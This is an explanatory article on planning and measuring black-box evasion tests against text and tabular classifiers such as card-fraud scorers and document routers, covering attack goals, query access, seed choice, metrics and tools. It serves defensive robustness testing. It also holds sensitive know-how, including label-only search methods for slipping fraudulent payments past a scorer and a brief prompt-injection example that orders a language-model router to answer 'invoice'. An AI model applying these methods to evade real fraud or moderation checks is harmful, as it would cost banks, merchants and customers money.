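# Black-box evasion testing of text and structured-data classifiers: targeted and untargeted attacks

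## What an evasion attack on a classifier is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Banks use classifiers to screen card payments, online platforms use them to moderate posts, and offices use them to sort incoming mail. An evasion attack alters an input to a finished classifier so that it gets the wrong label, without changing the classifier. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to a 1988 paper and to two groups who showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. Like a spammer, a black-box evasion tester submits altered inputs and sees only what comes back, and the tester's aim is to find how little alteration is enough to cause a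 wrong label.

### Scores, thresholds and two examples

A classifier can be written as a function f that gives a label f(x) to each input x. Most classifiers compute scores and derive the label from them. With two labels, 0 and 1, the model computes one score s(x), its estimate of how likely label 1 is. The label f(x) is 1 if s(x) is greater than a cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, use this form for misinformation detectors and note that the cut-off is typically 0.5.

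A card-fraud scorer, for example, takes one payment as a row of fields (amount, merchant type, country, age of the account) and labels it "fraud" or "legitimate". *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts worldwide losses to card payment fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024. Fraud is so rare among ordinary payments that checking each one by hand is impractical, so models do most of the screening.

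The other example is a document router in a company's accounts office. It labels each incoming document as an invoice, credit note, contract or complaint. (A credit note is a seller's notice that the buyer owes less than before.) The router computes a score for each of the four labels and returns the label with the highest score.

In either case, an attack has to move a score across a boundary, but not necessarily far beyond it. Przybyła and colleagues describe a real case in which a propaganda detector labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and succeeded by replacing "Despite" with "Given". The detector then returned "no propaganda" with 54.65% certainty, which puts the propaganda score at about 45%, a little under the usual cut-off.

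### What sets evasion apart

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by when they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, while poisoning happens during training, for instance when a fraudster slips mislabelled payments into the data the bank will use to build its next model. Prompt injection also happens at deployment. OWASP's *Input threats*, a chapter of the software-security non-profit's AI Exchange guide, distinguishes it from evasion because it gives the model manipulative commands rather than misleading data. If the router is a language model, a complaint with a few synonyms swapped in is an evasion attempt, while one with an added line ordering the model to answer "invoice" is prompt injection.

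### The two goals

Let x be the seed input, the unaltered document or payment from which the attack starts, and let y be its true label. A valid perturbation of x is a changed version x' that still deserves the label y and that somebody could produce in the real setting. The attacker's goal then takes one of two forms:

- Untargeted: find a valid x' such that f(x') ≠ y.
- Targeted: find a valid x' such that f(x') = t, where t is a label other than y that the attacker chose in advance.

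Suppose a branch manager wants the router to mislabel a customer's complaint. Any label except "complaint" will do, so the attack is untargeted and three of the router's four labels count as success. A supplier who wants its credit note paid as if it were an invoice needs the label "invoice", so that attack is targeted and fails if the router labels the note "contract". Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so for the same seed and the same permitted changes, the targeted goal can never be easier than the untargeted one.

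Published definitions vary a little. Vassilev and colleagues first describe evasion as changing an input's label to any class the attacker chooses, which is the targeted goal, but their discussion of methods allows for both goals. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write the untargeted goal as f(x') ≠ f(x), comparing the new label with the model's original label instead of the true label, y. The two versions agree when the model labels the seed correctly and differ when it does not. If the scorer already passes a certain fraud as legitimate, the attack meets f(x') ≠ y before it starts, but meets f(x') ≠ f(x) only when the scorer catches the fraud, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Starting only from seeds that the model labels correctly avoids both problems.

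### When there are only two labels

When a fraud scorer evaluates a fraudulent payment, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because the only label other than "fraud" is "legitimate". OWASP likewise notes that evasion of a yes/no classifier "belongs to both goals".

The direction of the error still has to be stated. A fraud that passes as legitimate costs the bank or the merchant money, and is the error thieves want. A legitimate payment that the scorer blocks leaves an honest customer unable to pay, and only someone with a grudge against a shop or a bank would want that.

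Some authors use the word "targeted" for this choice of direction. In the tests of Przybyła and colleagues, all on two-label tasks, a targeted attack starts only from non-credible texts that the model had correctly classified. This restricts the seeds but doesn't change the goal for each one. *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020), a study of text classifiers built on public models, likewise gives getting fake news classified as real as its example of a targeted goal. Such results are not comparable with targeted results from the four-label router, where choosing a target rules out two of the three wrong labels that would count as success in an untargeted attack.

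A success rate that omits the direction of the label change can mislead badly when one label is rare. In one of the public datasets that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of 284,807 card payments are frauds. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two frauds, so an untargeted success rate over that sample would measure almost only false alarms.

### What the attacker can see

Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box evasion attack as one in which the attacker has no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or training data and can only submit inputs and read the predictions. That leaves open how much a prediction contains. Suppose a tester lowers the amount of a fraudulent payment and resubmits it, and the score falls from 0.91 to 0.84:

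| Access | What the tester learns | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | "Fraud, 0.84" | score-based, soft-label, sometimes grey-box |
| Label only | "Fraud" | decision-based, label-based, hard-label |
| No queries | Nothing until the real attempt | transfer-based, blind |

With scores, the tester can see that the change helped and build on it. *SEP-Attack* (2026), a paper on text attacks, describes how the TextFooler program uses scores to find the words that matter most, then replaces words greedily. With labels alone, the payment is marked "fraud" before and after the change, so the tester can't distinguish a useful change from a useless one until the label flips. Hiding the scores is therefore a common defence, but OWASP points out that attackers can approximate a hidden score by submitting many similar inputs and seeing which ones change the output.

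That takes queries, which real services may limit, so tests often set a query budget for each seed. Estimates of how many queries an attacker needs are rough. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box techniques typically need under 1,000, while OWASP mentions thousands for an attacker with no knowledge of the model. OWASP calculates that 10,000 queries take about a week at one query a minute.

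An attacker who cannot query the real system can still mount a transfer attack by building or obtaining a substitute model that does a similar job, finding inputs that fool it, and sending those inputs to the real system. *VertAttack* (2024), a paper on text moderation, treats this case separately because websites rarely share the exact classifier they use. The "no queries" label needs checking here too, since some attackers train the substitute on the real model's answers, which requires querying it. Liang and colleagues call label-only access the most restrictive and realistic setting, although an attacker who cannot query at all has even less information.

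"Grey-box" is the least settled term, so a grey-box success rate means little without knowing what access the attacker had. Vassilev and colleagues use it for anything between full knowledge and none, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) classes access to a label and a confidence score as black-box, but notes that some earlier work called it grey-box. For Przybyła and colleagues, grey-box means access to scores, the training data and a general description of the architecture. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020), the grey-box attacker knows the classification rules but not their weights. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, the attacker has full access to the public model from which the developers built the victim, and can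 also query the victim itself. "Black-box" varies too. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses it only for attackers who receive labels, and calls those with no access "blind".

### What the attacker can change

The smallest unit an attack can change in a text is the character. A person can easily read "ca||" as "call", but a model may no longer recognise the word. A word-level attack swaps in a near-synonym, such as "coming" for "approaching". A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole sentence, so that "We have not received the goods" becomes "The goods never arrived". *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers, does this by paraphrase and by back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back).

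In tabular data, an attacker changes individual fields. For example, a thief can spend 640 instead of 900, or buy from a different kind of merchant. Zeng and colleagues point out that an attacker may influence the details of a transaction or what applicants report about themselves, but cannot freely edit credit-bureau records, the platform's internal risk scores or an account's history.

### Why "small" is hard to define

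Research on evasion developed mainly around images, where the size of a change is easy to express. An image is a grid of numbers, a perturbation r is another grid added to it, and a norm (a standard measure of length) gives the size of r. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) states the condition for evading an image classifier as f(x + r) ≠ f(x) with ‖r‖ₚ < ε. Under the infinity norm, for example, every pixel value must change by less than ε. If ε is too small for the eye to notice, a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so its true label stays the same. Even for images, the norm is an imperfect measure of visible change, since a slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but is far from the original by the norm.

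Text can only be changed in discrete steps, and Przybyła and colleagues observe that it has no equivalent of imperceptible noise. The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Deleting "not" from "the goods were not damaged" reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. Liang and colleagues therefore cap the share of words changed and prefer the replacement that keeps the sentence closest to the original according to a model of sentence meaning. Where to set such limits is largely a matter of judgement.

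The propaganda example shows how difficult that judgement can be. Changing "Despite" to "Given" is a one-word edit, but it turns a concession into a reason. The altered sentence is plausibly still valid because it keeps the loaded word "hysteria", so a human would still call it propaganda. Validity depends on the true label, which can stay the same even if the meaning shifts somewhat. Researchers also disagree about whether the change must be unnoticeable to readers. *VertAttack* requires only that humans still understand the original meaning, and lists several earlier attacks that did not require unnoticeable changes either.

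In tabular data, even a tiny change can produce an impossible record. Models usually store a category as a list of zeros with a single 1, so a card type might be (1, 0, 0). An image-style attack can shift this slightly to (0.9, 0.1, 0), which matches no real card type. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) class an altered record as invalid if it has fractional categories, or if a field has two active categories or none. Fields also depend on each other. A loan's instalment follows from its amount, rate and term, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Zeng and colleagues note that a lender's software can reject a record that breaks such a rule before the model scores it. Even a record that obeys every rule may stand out. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025)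 finds that norm-limited attacks ignore the correlations between fields and often produce statistical outliers.

No agreed measure has replaced the norm. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that nobody had compared the measures proposed for tables with each other or with human judgement, and falls back on ordinary straight-line distance, alongside explicit rules for the fields. Silva and colleagues combine that distance for numerical fields with a count of switched positions for categories, and discount attacks that exceed a plausibility threshold. Their threshold is generous enough to allow one switch in every categorical field at once, so an attack that changed a payment's merchant type, card type and country together could still count in full.

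## How test cases are chosen and success is counted

An evasion test estimates how often somebody could cause a particular harmful error, so planning starts by identifying that error. For the fraud scorer, it is a payment on a stolen card that passes as legitimate. For the document router, the worst error is probably a credit note labelled as an invoice, because the company then pays a supplier who owes it money. A misrouted complaint does less damage, though still some if nobody answers the customer. Other errors hardly matter, such as a contract filed among the complaints, because a clerk forwards it.

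The error that would do harm determines the attack's goal and which class it starts from. The fraud test tries to get cases of "fraud" classified as "legitimate". The router needs two tests, a targeted one that tries to get a "credit note" classified as an "invoice" and an untargeted one that tries to get complaints classified as anything else. Their results should be reported separately, because a pooled success rate could look reassuringly low even if most of the attacks on credit notes succeeded.

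### Fitting the attack to the input and the access

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present an open-source library that builds every text attack from four parts:

- A goal function decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded.
- Constraints decide whether a changed text is an acceptable version of the original.
- A transformation generates candidate changes, such as synonyms for a word.
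- A search method picks which candidates to submit and which to build on.

New attacks often differ from older ones in only one or two parts. The scheme also works for payments, where the transformation changes a field and the constraints are the rules that hold for every real payment.

The right search method depends on the attacker's access to the model. If the classifier returns scores, a program can build on each change that helps. Some programs instead estimate the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, by changing the input slightly and watching the output. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out that estimating the gradient makes no sense for models whose output does not vary smoothly. A fraud scorer built from decision trees is one such model. Lowering a payment from 900 to 899 will usually leave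 its score unchanged, so random or evolutionary search is a better choice.

Attacks that use only the model's labels often work backwards from an input that already gets the wanted label. Suya and colleagues describe image attacks that start with such a picture and move it towards the seed, the original image, for as long as the label holds. A tester can do something similar with payments by starting from a legitimate purchase and changing its details one at a time to match the fraudulent one, stopping just before the scorer flags it.

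### Seeds and target labels

Seeds normally come from inputs that the model labels correctly. Suppose a scorer catches 80 of 100 frauds and an attack gets 48 of those 80 past it. If the tester also counted the 20 frauds that the scorer had already missed as successes, the success rate would be 68% instead of 60%, even though the attack didn't cause those 20 misses.

Every label involved in a harmful error needs its own seeds, because a model can be hard to fool on one label and easy to fool on another. A router might recognise invoices by their layout and fixed phrases but complaints only by a few angry words. OWASP's *AI security testing*, another chapter of its AI Exchange guide, tells testers to draw known samples from all classes and to add samples that belong to none, which for the router could include a job application. None of the router's four labels is correct for such an input,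 so its results should be counted separately.

A random sample of correctly labelled frauds gives a fair average success rate. Choosing seeds near the threshold inflates the rate, because those are easier to push below it. Suppose that 20 of the 80 caught frauds have scores just above the cut-off, and that the attack gets 18 of them past the scorer, along with 30 of the 60 that have higher scores. The success rate is 90% in the first group, 50% in the second and 60% overall. A test that used only borderline cases would report 90% and make the scorer look much weaker than it is. Thieves don't choose at random, though, and may favour purchases that already look almost normal, so it is also worth recording each seed's starting score and reporting the success rate by score band.

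The seeds should also be new to the model, since it may be unusually confident about examples from its training data. They should be reasonably independent too, because forty payments by one gang using one method are closer to one case than to forty.

For a targeted test, the tester must also choose the target labels. The router's four labels allow 12 combinations of true label and target. With 50 seeds for each combination and up to 200 queries per seed, testing them all could take 120,000 queries, most of them on errors nobody would want to cause. Testing the harmful combinations thoroughly usually makes more sense. If no target is obviously harmful, the tester can draw one at random for each seed or try every target in turn. Targeting the label with the second-highest score makes the task easier, often nearly as easy as an untargeted attack, while targeting the label with the lowest score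 makes it harder. A targeted success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the tester chose the targets.

### Limits on change, query budget and stopping rule

The limits on how a test case may be changed should depend on what the attacker controls and what would get past other checks. For example, a supplier can reword a credit note, but it must remain a credit note with the same amounts and order numbers. The tester should set these limits before seeing any results, because loosening them afterwards almost always raises the success rate.

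The query budget also depends on the attacker. Someone with one stolen card may get only a handful of attempts before the bank blocks it, while a gang with hundreds of cards can spread its attempts among them. Since nobody knows the true figure, reporting success at several budgets is more useful than arguing for one, because it distinguishes a scorer that can be evaded after five attempts from one that can be evaded only after 500.

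Finally, the plan has to define when an attack stops. Stopping at the first success uses the fewest queries, while continuing in search of a smaller change uses more but gives subtler examples, so results obtained under the two rules are not comparable. An attack counts as a failure for a seed if it exhausts its budget without success or produces only invalid inputs. If the model can give different outputs for the same input, the tester should resubmit each apparent success before counting it.

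### Two short test plans

The figures below are examples and would need adjusting for a real system.

| | Fraud scorer | Document router |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful error | A fraudulent payment passes | The company pays a credit note as an invoice, or a complaint goes astray |
| Goal | "Fraud" to "legitimate" | Targeted: "credit note" to "invoice". Untargeted: "complaint" to any other label |
| Access | Label only, since a thief sees just "approved" or "declined" | Scores, as a worst case, followed by a transfer attack, since suppliers see no output |
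| Method | Start from legitimate purchases and restore the fraud's details | Swap words, then rephrase sentences, guided by the scores |
| Seeds | 100 random confirmed frauds, new to the model; attack those it catches | 150 credit notes and 150 complaints, correctly labelled, from many senders |
| Allowed changes | Amount (down to half), merchant type and time of day | Up to 10% of words for swaps; a clerk must still recognise the document, and amounts, names and order numbers stay fixed |
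| Query budget | 50 per seed | 500 per seed |
| Stopping rule | First approval, or budget spent | First label that meets the goal, confirmed by resubmission, or budget spent |
| Control | Random permitted changes, with the same budget | Random permitted rewordings, with the same budget |
| Main results | Success rate and recall under attack | A success rate for each of the two goals |

The router plan gives its attacker more information than a real supplier would have, so a low success rate would be fairly reassuring. The plan adds a transfer attack because a high success rate would not show whether the attack works without scores.

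### Measures of success

Recall is the share of inputs with a given label that the model finds. Let N be the number of frauds in the test, C the number that the scorer catches before the attack, and S the number of those that the attack gets through. Then:

- attack success rate = S / C
- recall before the attack = C / N
- recall under attack = (C − S) / N

The third also equals the original recall multiplied by (1 − attack success rate). In the example, N is 100, C is 80 and S is 48, so the attack success rate is 48/80, or 60%, and recall falls from 80% to 32%.

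Attack success rate and recall under attack can rank models differently. If a weaker scorer caught 40 of the 100 frauds and lost 8 of them to the attack, the attack's success rate would be 20%, which looks much better for the scorer than 60%, but recall under attack would be the same 32%. Someone choosing between scorers needs both numbers, along with the recall before the attack.

Accuracy under attack is the equivalent measure for inputs of all labels. It suits the router if the labels are reasonably balanced, but is nearly useless for payments. In the card dataset, an attack that got every fraud through would lower accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points.

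Queries per success can mean the average number of queries in successful attacks, or the total number of queries in all attacks divided by the number of successes. Suppose the 48 successful attacks took 12 queries each on average, while the 32 failures used their full budget of 50. The first measure is 12, but the attacker made 2,176 queries in total, or about 45 for every fraud that got through. The second measure better reflects the attacker's effort. Caching also affects the count. Morris and colleagues store the model's answers so that their program doesn't have to query the same text twice, which made one attack five times faster. On a live system, repeated submissions count against the rate limit unless the attacker stores the answers too.

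The share of words changed is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the text, so three changes in a 60-word complaint make 5%. For payments, testers can count the changed fields, but should also report how much each one changed, since cutting the amount from 900 to 890 and cutting it to 9 both change one field. Researchers usually average these figures over successful attacks only. This can make a weak attack look better than it is, because it succeeds on the easy seeds, where changing a word or two is enough, and its failures on the hard ones are left out of the average. Testers can avoid this by comparing two attacks only on seeds where both succeeded.

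A similarity score is meant to measure how much of the meaning survives. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, u for the original and v for the altered version. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Several of the attacks in Morris and colleagues' library reject any candidate whose score falls below a set minimum, so a high average afterwards partly reflects this filter. Only human readers can settle whether the score tracks meaning as people understand it.

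Excluding invalid successes can lower the success rate considerably. If a fraud analyst judged that 12 of the 48 successes were purchases no thief could make or would want, the rate would fall from 60% (48/80) to 45% (36/80).

### How far the numbers can be trusted

A success rate from 80 seeds is an estimate. For an observed rate p from n seeds, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

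(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.6 and n = 80, the interval runs from about 49% to 70%. Halving its width would take about four times as many seeds. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which seeds were drawn, so the success rate could fall outside it with a better attack, a larger budget or next year's frauds.

A result of zero successes also has a confidence interval. If an attack succeeds on a share q of inputs, the chance that it fails on 100 independent seeds in a row is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. With q = 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. A test with no successes in 100 trials is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of almost 3%, or about 300 payments on 10,000 frauds a month. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 trials with no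 successes.

Testers comparing two attacks should run both on the same seeds and analyse the results in pairs. Suppose attack A gets 48 of the 80 frauds past the classifier and attack B gets 40 past. If the attacks ran on different samples, a gap that size could easily be chance. But suppose they ran on the same frauds, and A succeeded on every one that B did plus eight more. If the attacks were equally good, each of those eight would be as likely to favour B as A, and the chance of all eight favouring the same attack would be 1 in 128.

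### Random changes as a control

A payment may get past the scorer after a random change, so the test needs a control that replaces the chosen changes with random ones of the same size, under the same limits. If random changes got 20 of the 80 frauds past the scorer, then 25 of the attack's 60 percentage points could be achieved without choosing the changes. That would also show a weakness in the scorer, since thieves vary their purchases anyway.

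The random-change control must get the same number of attempts as the search method. If a single random change has a 1% chance of getting a given fraud past the classifier, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 39%. Comparing a 50-query search with one random change per fraud would credit the search method for successes that came mostly from having more attempts.

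### Why one failed attack proves little

A valid success proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that one method, with one budget and one set of limits, did not find one. For example, Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on a small neural network that sorts film-review sentences into positive and negative. The network's accuracy on unaltered sentences was 77.3%. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

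| Attack | What it changes | Accuracy under attack | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Words, chosen with the model's gradients | 64.6% | 16% |
| Pruthi | Characters, imitating typing errors | 59.0% | 24% |
| BAE | Words, using a language model's suggestions | 25.5% | 67% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 23.5% | 70% |
| TextFooler | Words, using near-synonyms | 2.2% | 97% |

A tester who had tried only HotFlip would have called the model fairly robust. HotFlip is the only one of the five attacks that uses the model's internals, so greater access did not produce a stronger attack. The attacks have different limits on how they can change the input, which probably explains part of the spread in results, so the table does not cleanly rank them.

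Training the model on DeepWordBug's altered sentences raised its accuracy to 44.7% under that attack, but only to 13.4% under TextFooler. If developers retest a model with the same attack they used to fix it, the result will overstate how robust the model is. The retest should include at least one attack they didn't use for the fix.

### What goes wrong when researchers compare attacks

An attack can also fail because the tester ran it badly or gave it too few resources. Suya and colleagues found such problems throughout the research on attacks against image classifiers. They sort attacks by whether the attacker can query the model, how much each response reveals, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Papers often compare a new attack with an older one whose attacker knows less.

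One such paper introduced ODS-RGF, an attack that uses substitute models as well as scores from the real one. It needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for the older Square Attack, which uses no substitutes. The apparent advance came from the extra information, as Suya and colleagues showed by letting Square Attack use substitutes too. They first tried images prepared on the substitutes, then ran Square Attack only on those that had failed. This simple combination needed 117 queries on average and succeeded every time, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time.

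Attacks that use more of a classifier's output are not always more successful. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely labels, and Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this setting. They adapted Square Attack to it, and in a targeted test where only the top label's score was visible, their version clearly beat the existing attack. But a label-only attack, which doesn't use the score, mostly beat both. A tester with access to scores should therefore still try some label-only attacks.

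Their second complaint is that researchers usually run each transfer attack for the same number of rounds, although a round may take far longer in one attack than in another. In a targeted comparison, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM after equal rounds. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it took the lead when each had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% at the customary 40 rounds to nearly 80% with more rounds. Suya and colleagues conclude that running time is a fairer measure than rounds, because an attacker cares about what is achievable with the time and equipment available.

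A transfer attack produces a new version of the input in every round, and the attacker must choose which one to send without seeing how the real model would respond. Stopping as soon as the substitute is fooled can be too early. In experiments by Suya and colleagues, the substitute was fooled almost immediately, while success against the real model was still low and kept rising for many more rounds. Running for as long as possible can also reduce success. Against a model trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten rounds, although the attack kept improving by its own measure on the substitute. Their paper offers no reliable way to choose. A tester should at least settle on a rule in advance, since picking the best version after seeing the real model's outputs amounts to querying it.

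They also recommend harder tests. When the limits are generous, most attacks on ordinary image models succeed nearly 100% of the time, which makes them hard to compare. Halving the permitted change lowered some attacks' success rates below 60%, and against the hardened model the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. All of this evidence comes from images, and Suya and colleagues say there is little evidence that results carry over to security applications. The numbers may not apply to payments or documents, but the reasoning about equal information and equal time does not depend on images.

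### The OWASP procedure and its pass rule

OWASP sets out a test that ends in a verdict. It begins with feasibility, which covers whether an altered input would get past anomaly detection and human checks, and whether an attacker could create it at all given how the system collects its data. The tester then searches for harmful inputs in up to four ways:

1. with the model's parameters, if an attacker could plausibly obtain them;
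2. with only the model's outputs;
3. on a substitute model, trying the results on the real one;
4. by educated guesses based on knowledge of the field, such as swapping in synonyms or typing errors.

Once a search finds a feasible input with unacceptable consequences, no further searches are needed. Otherwise, testers keep searching until they have spent as much effort as the assumed attacker would be able and willing to spend. If it is unclear whether an input is feasible, a separate test checks whether existing defences would block it or whether someone could actually produce it.

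OWASP's example is a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester judges that an attacker is very unlikely to steal the model, so the tester skips the first search. The second search finds some wrong answers, but none that are both feasible and harmful. The assumed attacker is an experienced machine-learning expert with several days available, so the tester trains a substitute model on an available database of horse pictures. One image prepared using the substitute causes unacceptable harm when it is given to the real model, so the system fails the test.

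Under this pass rule, one feasible input with unacceptable consequences is enough to fail the system, and its developers must add protection and repeat the test until it passes. The rule makes sense when a single error would be a disaster, such as paying a credit note for several million. It works less well for ordinary card fraud. The example scorer misses 20 frauds in 100 before anyone attacks it, so if one missed fraud were unacceptable, it would fail without a test. OWASP notes that in some uses only a series or class of evasions reaches an unacceptable level of harm. For a fraud scorer, this suggests setting a limit on the rate of missed frauds. A bank might require, for example, that the lower end of the confidence interval for recall under attack be above 60%.

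The result under the one-input rule also depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. If 1% of seeds have a harmful variant that the attack can find, a test with 100 seeds has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a test with 500 seeds has a 99% chance. A pass therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of seeds, the attacks and the budget. A failure may not show whether the attack works on one document in a thousand or on half of them, because the tester may stop at the first harmful input.

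Elsewhere in the same chapter, OWASP asks for findings on agentic AI (systems that take actions through a language model) to include how often an attack reproduces, because the same input can have different results from one run to the next. Classifiers usually give the same answer to the same input, but results still vary from seed to seed, so it makes sense to report rates for them too. A good report on the router would give both the success rate for credit notes and the most damaging example.

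### Tools that automate the work

TextAttack automates the search on text. It can run any of 16 published attacks on a user's own classifier, with goal functions for targeted and untargeted attacks, and report accuracy under attack. It is built for classifiers that return an array of scores, so testing one that returns only a label takes some adaptation. IBM Research's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers tables as well as text, images, audio and video. According to OWASP, it works with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular libraries for tree-based models, so it is the more natural choice for the fraud scorer. Microsoft's Counterfit began as a wrapper that let security staff run attacks from both libraries. A December 2021 update added other kinds of attack, such as copying a model from its answers. With any of these tools, the tester still has to decide which errors are harmful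 and which fields a thief controls, and those decisions largely determine the result.

There is little evidence that the tools are still maintained. OWASP's reviews describe regular updates to both ART and TextAttack, but their usage figures date from 2024, and the TextAttack review wrongly attributes the library to the University of Maryland and Google Research instead of the University of Virginia and MIT. The Counterfit announcement is even older, from 2021, and doesn't show whether the tool is still maintained. Before relying on any of the three, a team should look up the latest release and check that it can reproduce a published result.

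### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be resilient to outsiders who try to alter their outputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to "adversarial examples or model evasion". The article sets no maximum success rate and prescribes no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. The rules for the uses listed as high-risk in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Most of the supporting technical standards were still unfinished at that point. An ordinary card-fraud scorer appears to fall outside Annex III, which covers systems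 that assess people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. However, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the exception only where fraud detection is the main intended purpose, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A lender's credit-scoring model that also flags fraud would therefore remain high-risk. So would a system that looks for signs of fraud in applications for essential public benefits, which the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives as an example of a high-risk use.

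## What theory says about the cost of an attack

### How the costs of the two goals are related

Let c(x, x') be the cost of changing the seed x into x', in whatever unit suits the test, such as words swapped or money forgone. The cheapest targeted attack and the cheapest untargeted attack then cost

D_t(x) = min { c(x, x') : x' is valid and f(x') = t }

D_U(x) = min { c(x, x') : x' is valid and f(x') ≠ y }

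*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise treats both goals as one minimisation with different sets of allowed labels. Any input with a wrong label has some particular wrong label, so an input that meets the untargeted goal also meets one of the targeted goals. It follows that

D_U(x) = min over all t ≠ y of D_t(x).

Suppose an attacker has a limit of B per seed and always finds a successful attack within that limit if one exists. The untargeted attack succeeds whenever at least one D_t(x) is at most B. On the same seeds, its success rate is therefore at least the highest targeted rate and at most the sum of the targeted rates. If this attacker could get 30% of complaints classified as contracts, 15% as credit notes and 10% as invoices, the untargeted rate would be between 30% and 55%, depending on how much those groups overlap.

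A targeted attack can require a much larger change to the input than an untargeted one, as a small linear model shows. Suppose an input has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, both starting at 0. The true label y always scores 0, label a scores x₁ − 0.8, and label b scores x₂ − 2.1. The boundaries with a and b are therefore 0.8 and 2.1 away. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on image classifiers, explains that the shortest way out of a region with flat boundaries is straight towards the nearest one. The smallest successful untargeted attack therefore raises x₁ by just over 0.8. A targeted attack towards label b must raise x₂ by just over 2.1, which is about 2.6 times as far. With a budget (the largest change allowed) of 1, only the untargeted attack succeeds, while with a budget of 2.5 both do. A test can therefore miss the difference between the two goals if its budget is very small or very large.

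A third label can increase the distance a targeted attack has to cover. If b scored 2x₁ − 4.2 instead, it would still overtake y at a distance of 2.1, but a would already score higher than both. Label b would have the highest score only beyond 3.4, so the distance to its boundary with y would understate how far the attack has to move the input.

Testers can report targeted results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest one, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does. In the original example, the cost is 1.45 on average for a random wrong label, 0.8 for the easiest and 2.1 for the hardest. The cost for the easiest target is always the same as for an untargeted attack.

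### Why measured results can break the relation

A real search finds some change that works, which may not be the cheapest, and it can miss a success altogether. Targeted attacks can then appear to do better than untargeted ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, accepts that the untargeted goal is easier in theory but warns that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes gives better results. Many untargeted programs push down the score of the correct label, while targeted programs push up the score of the target, and these can lead to different choices. Suppose a search on a complaint can choose between two word swaps:

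| | Complaint | Contract | Invoice | Credit note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After swap A | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After swap B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An untargeted search that minimises the "complaint" score picks swap A, which leaves "complaint" 0.12 ahead. A search aimed at "contract" picks swap B, which leaves "complaint" only 0.02 ahead, so one more small change may be enough to change the label.

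If targeted attacks succeed more often than untargeted ones on the same seeds and with the same limits, the untargeted search is weak. The tester can correct the untargeted rate by counting every targeted success as an untargeted one too. But targeting three labels in turn may take three times as many queries, so the untargeted search should be allowed the same total number of queries.

### Whether the gap shrinks in large inputs

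The cost relation doesn't show how much more a targeted attack costs than an untargeted one. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the extra cost is small for inputs with many features and shrinks as the number of features grows. Their argument uses concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. If the classifier assigns the target label to such a region, most inputs are near it.

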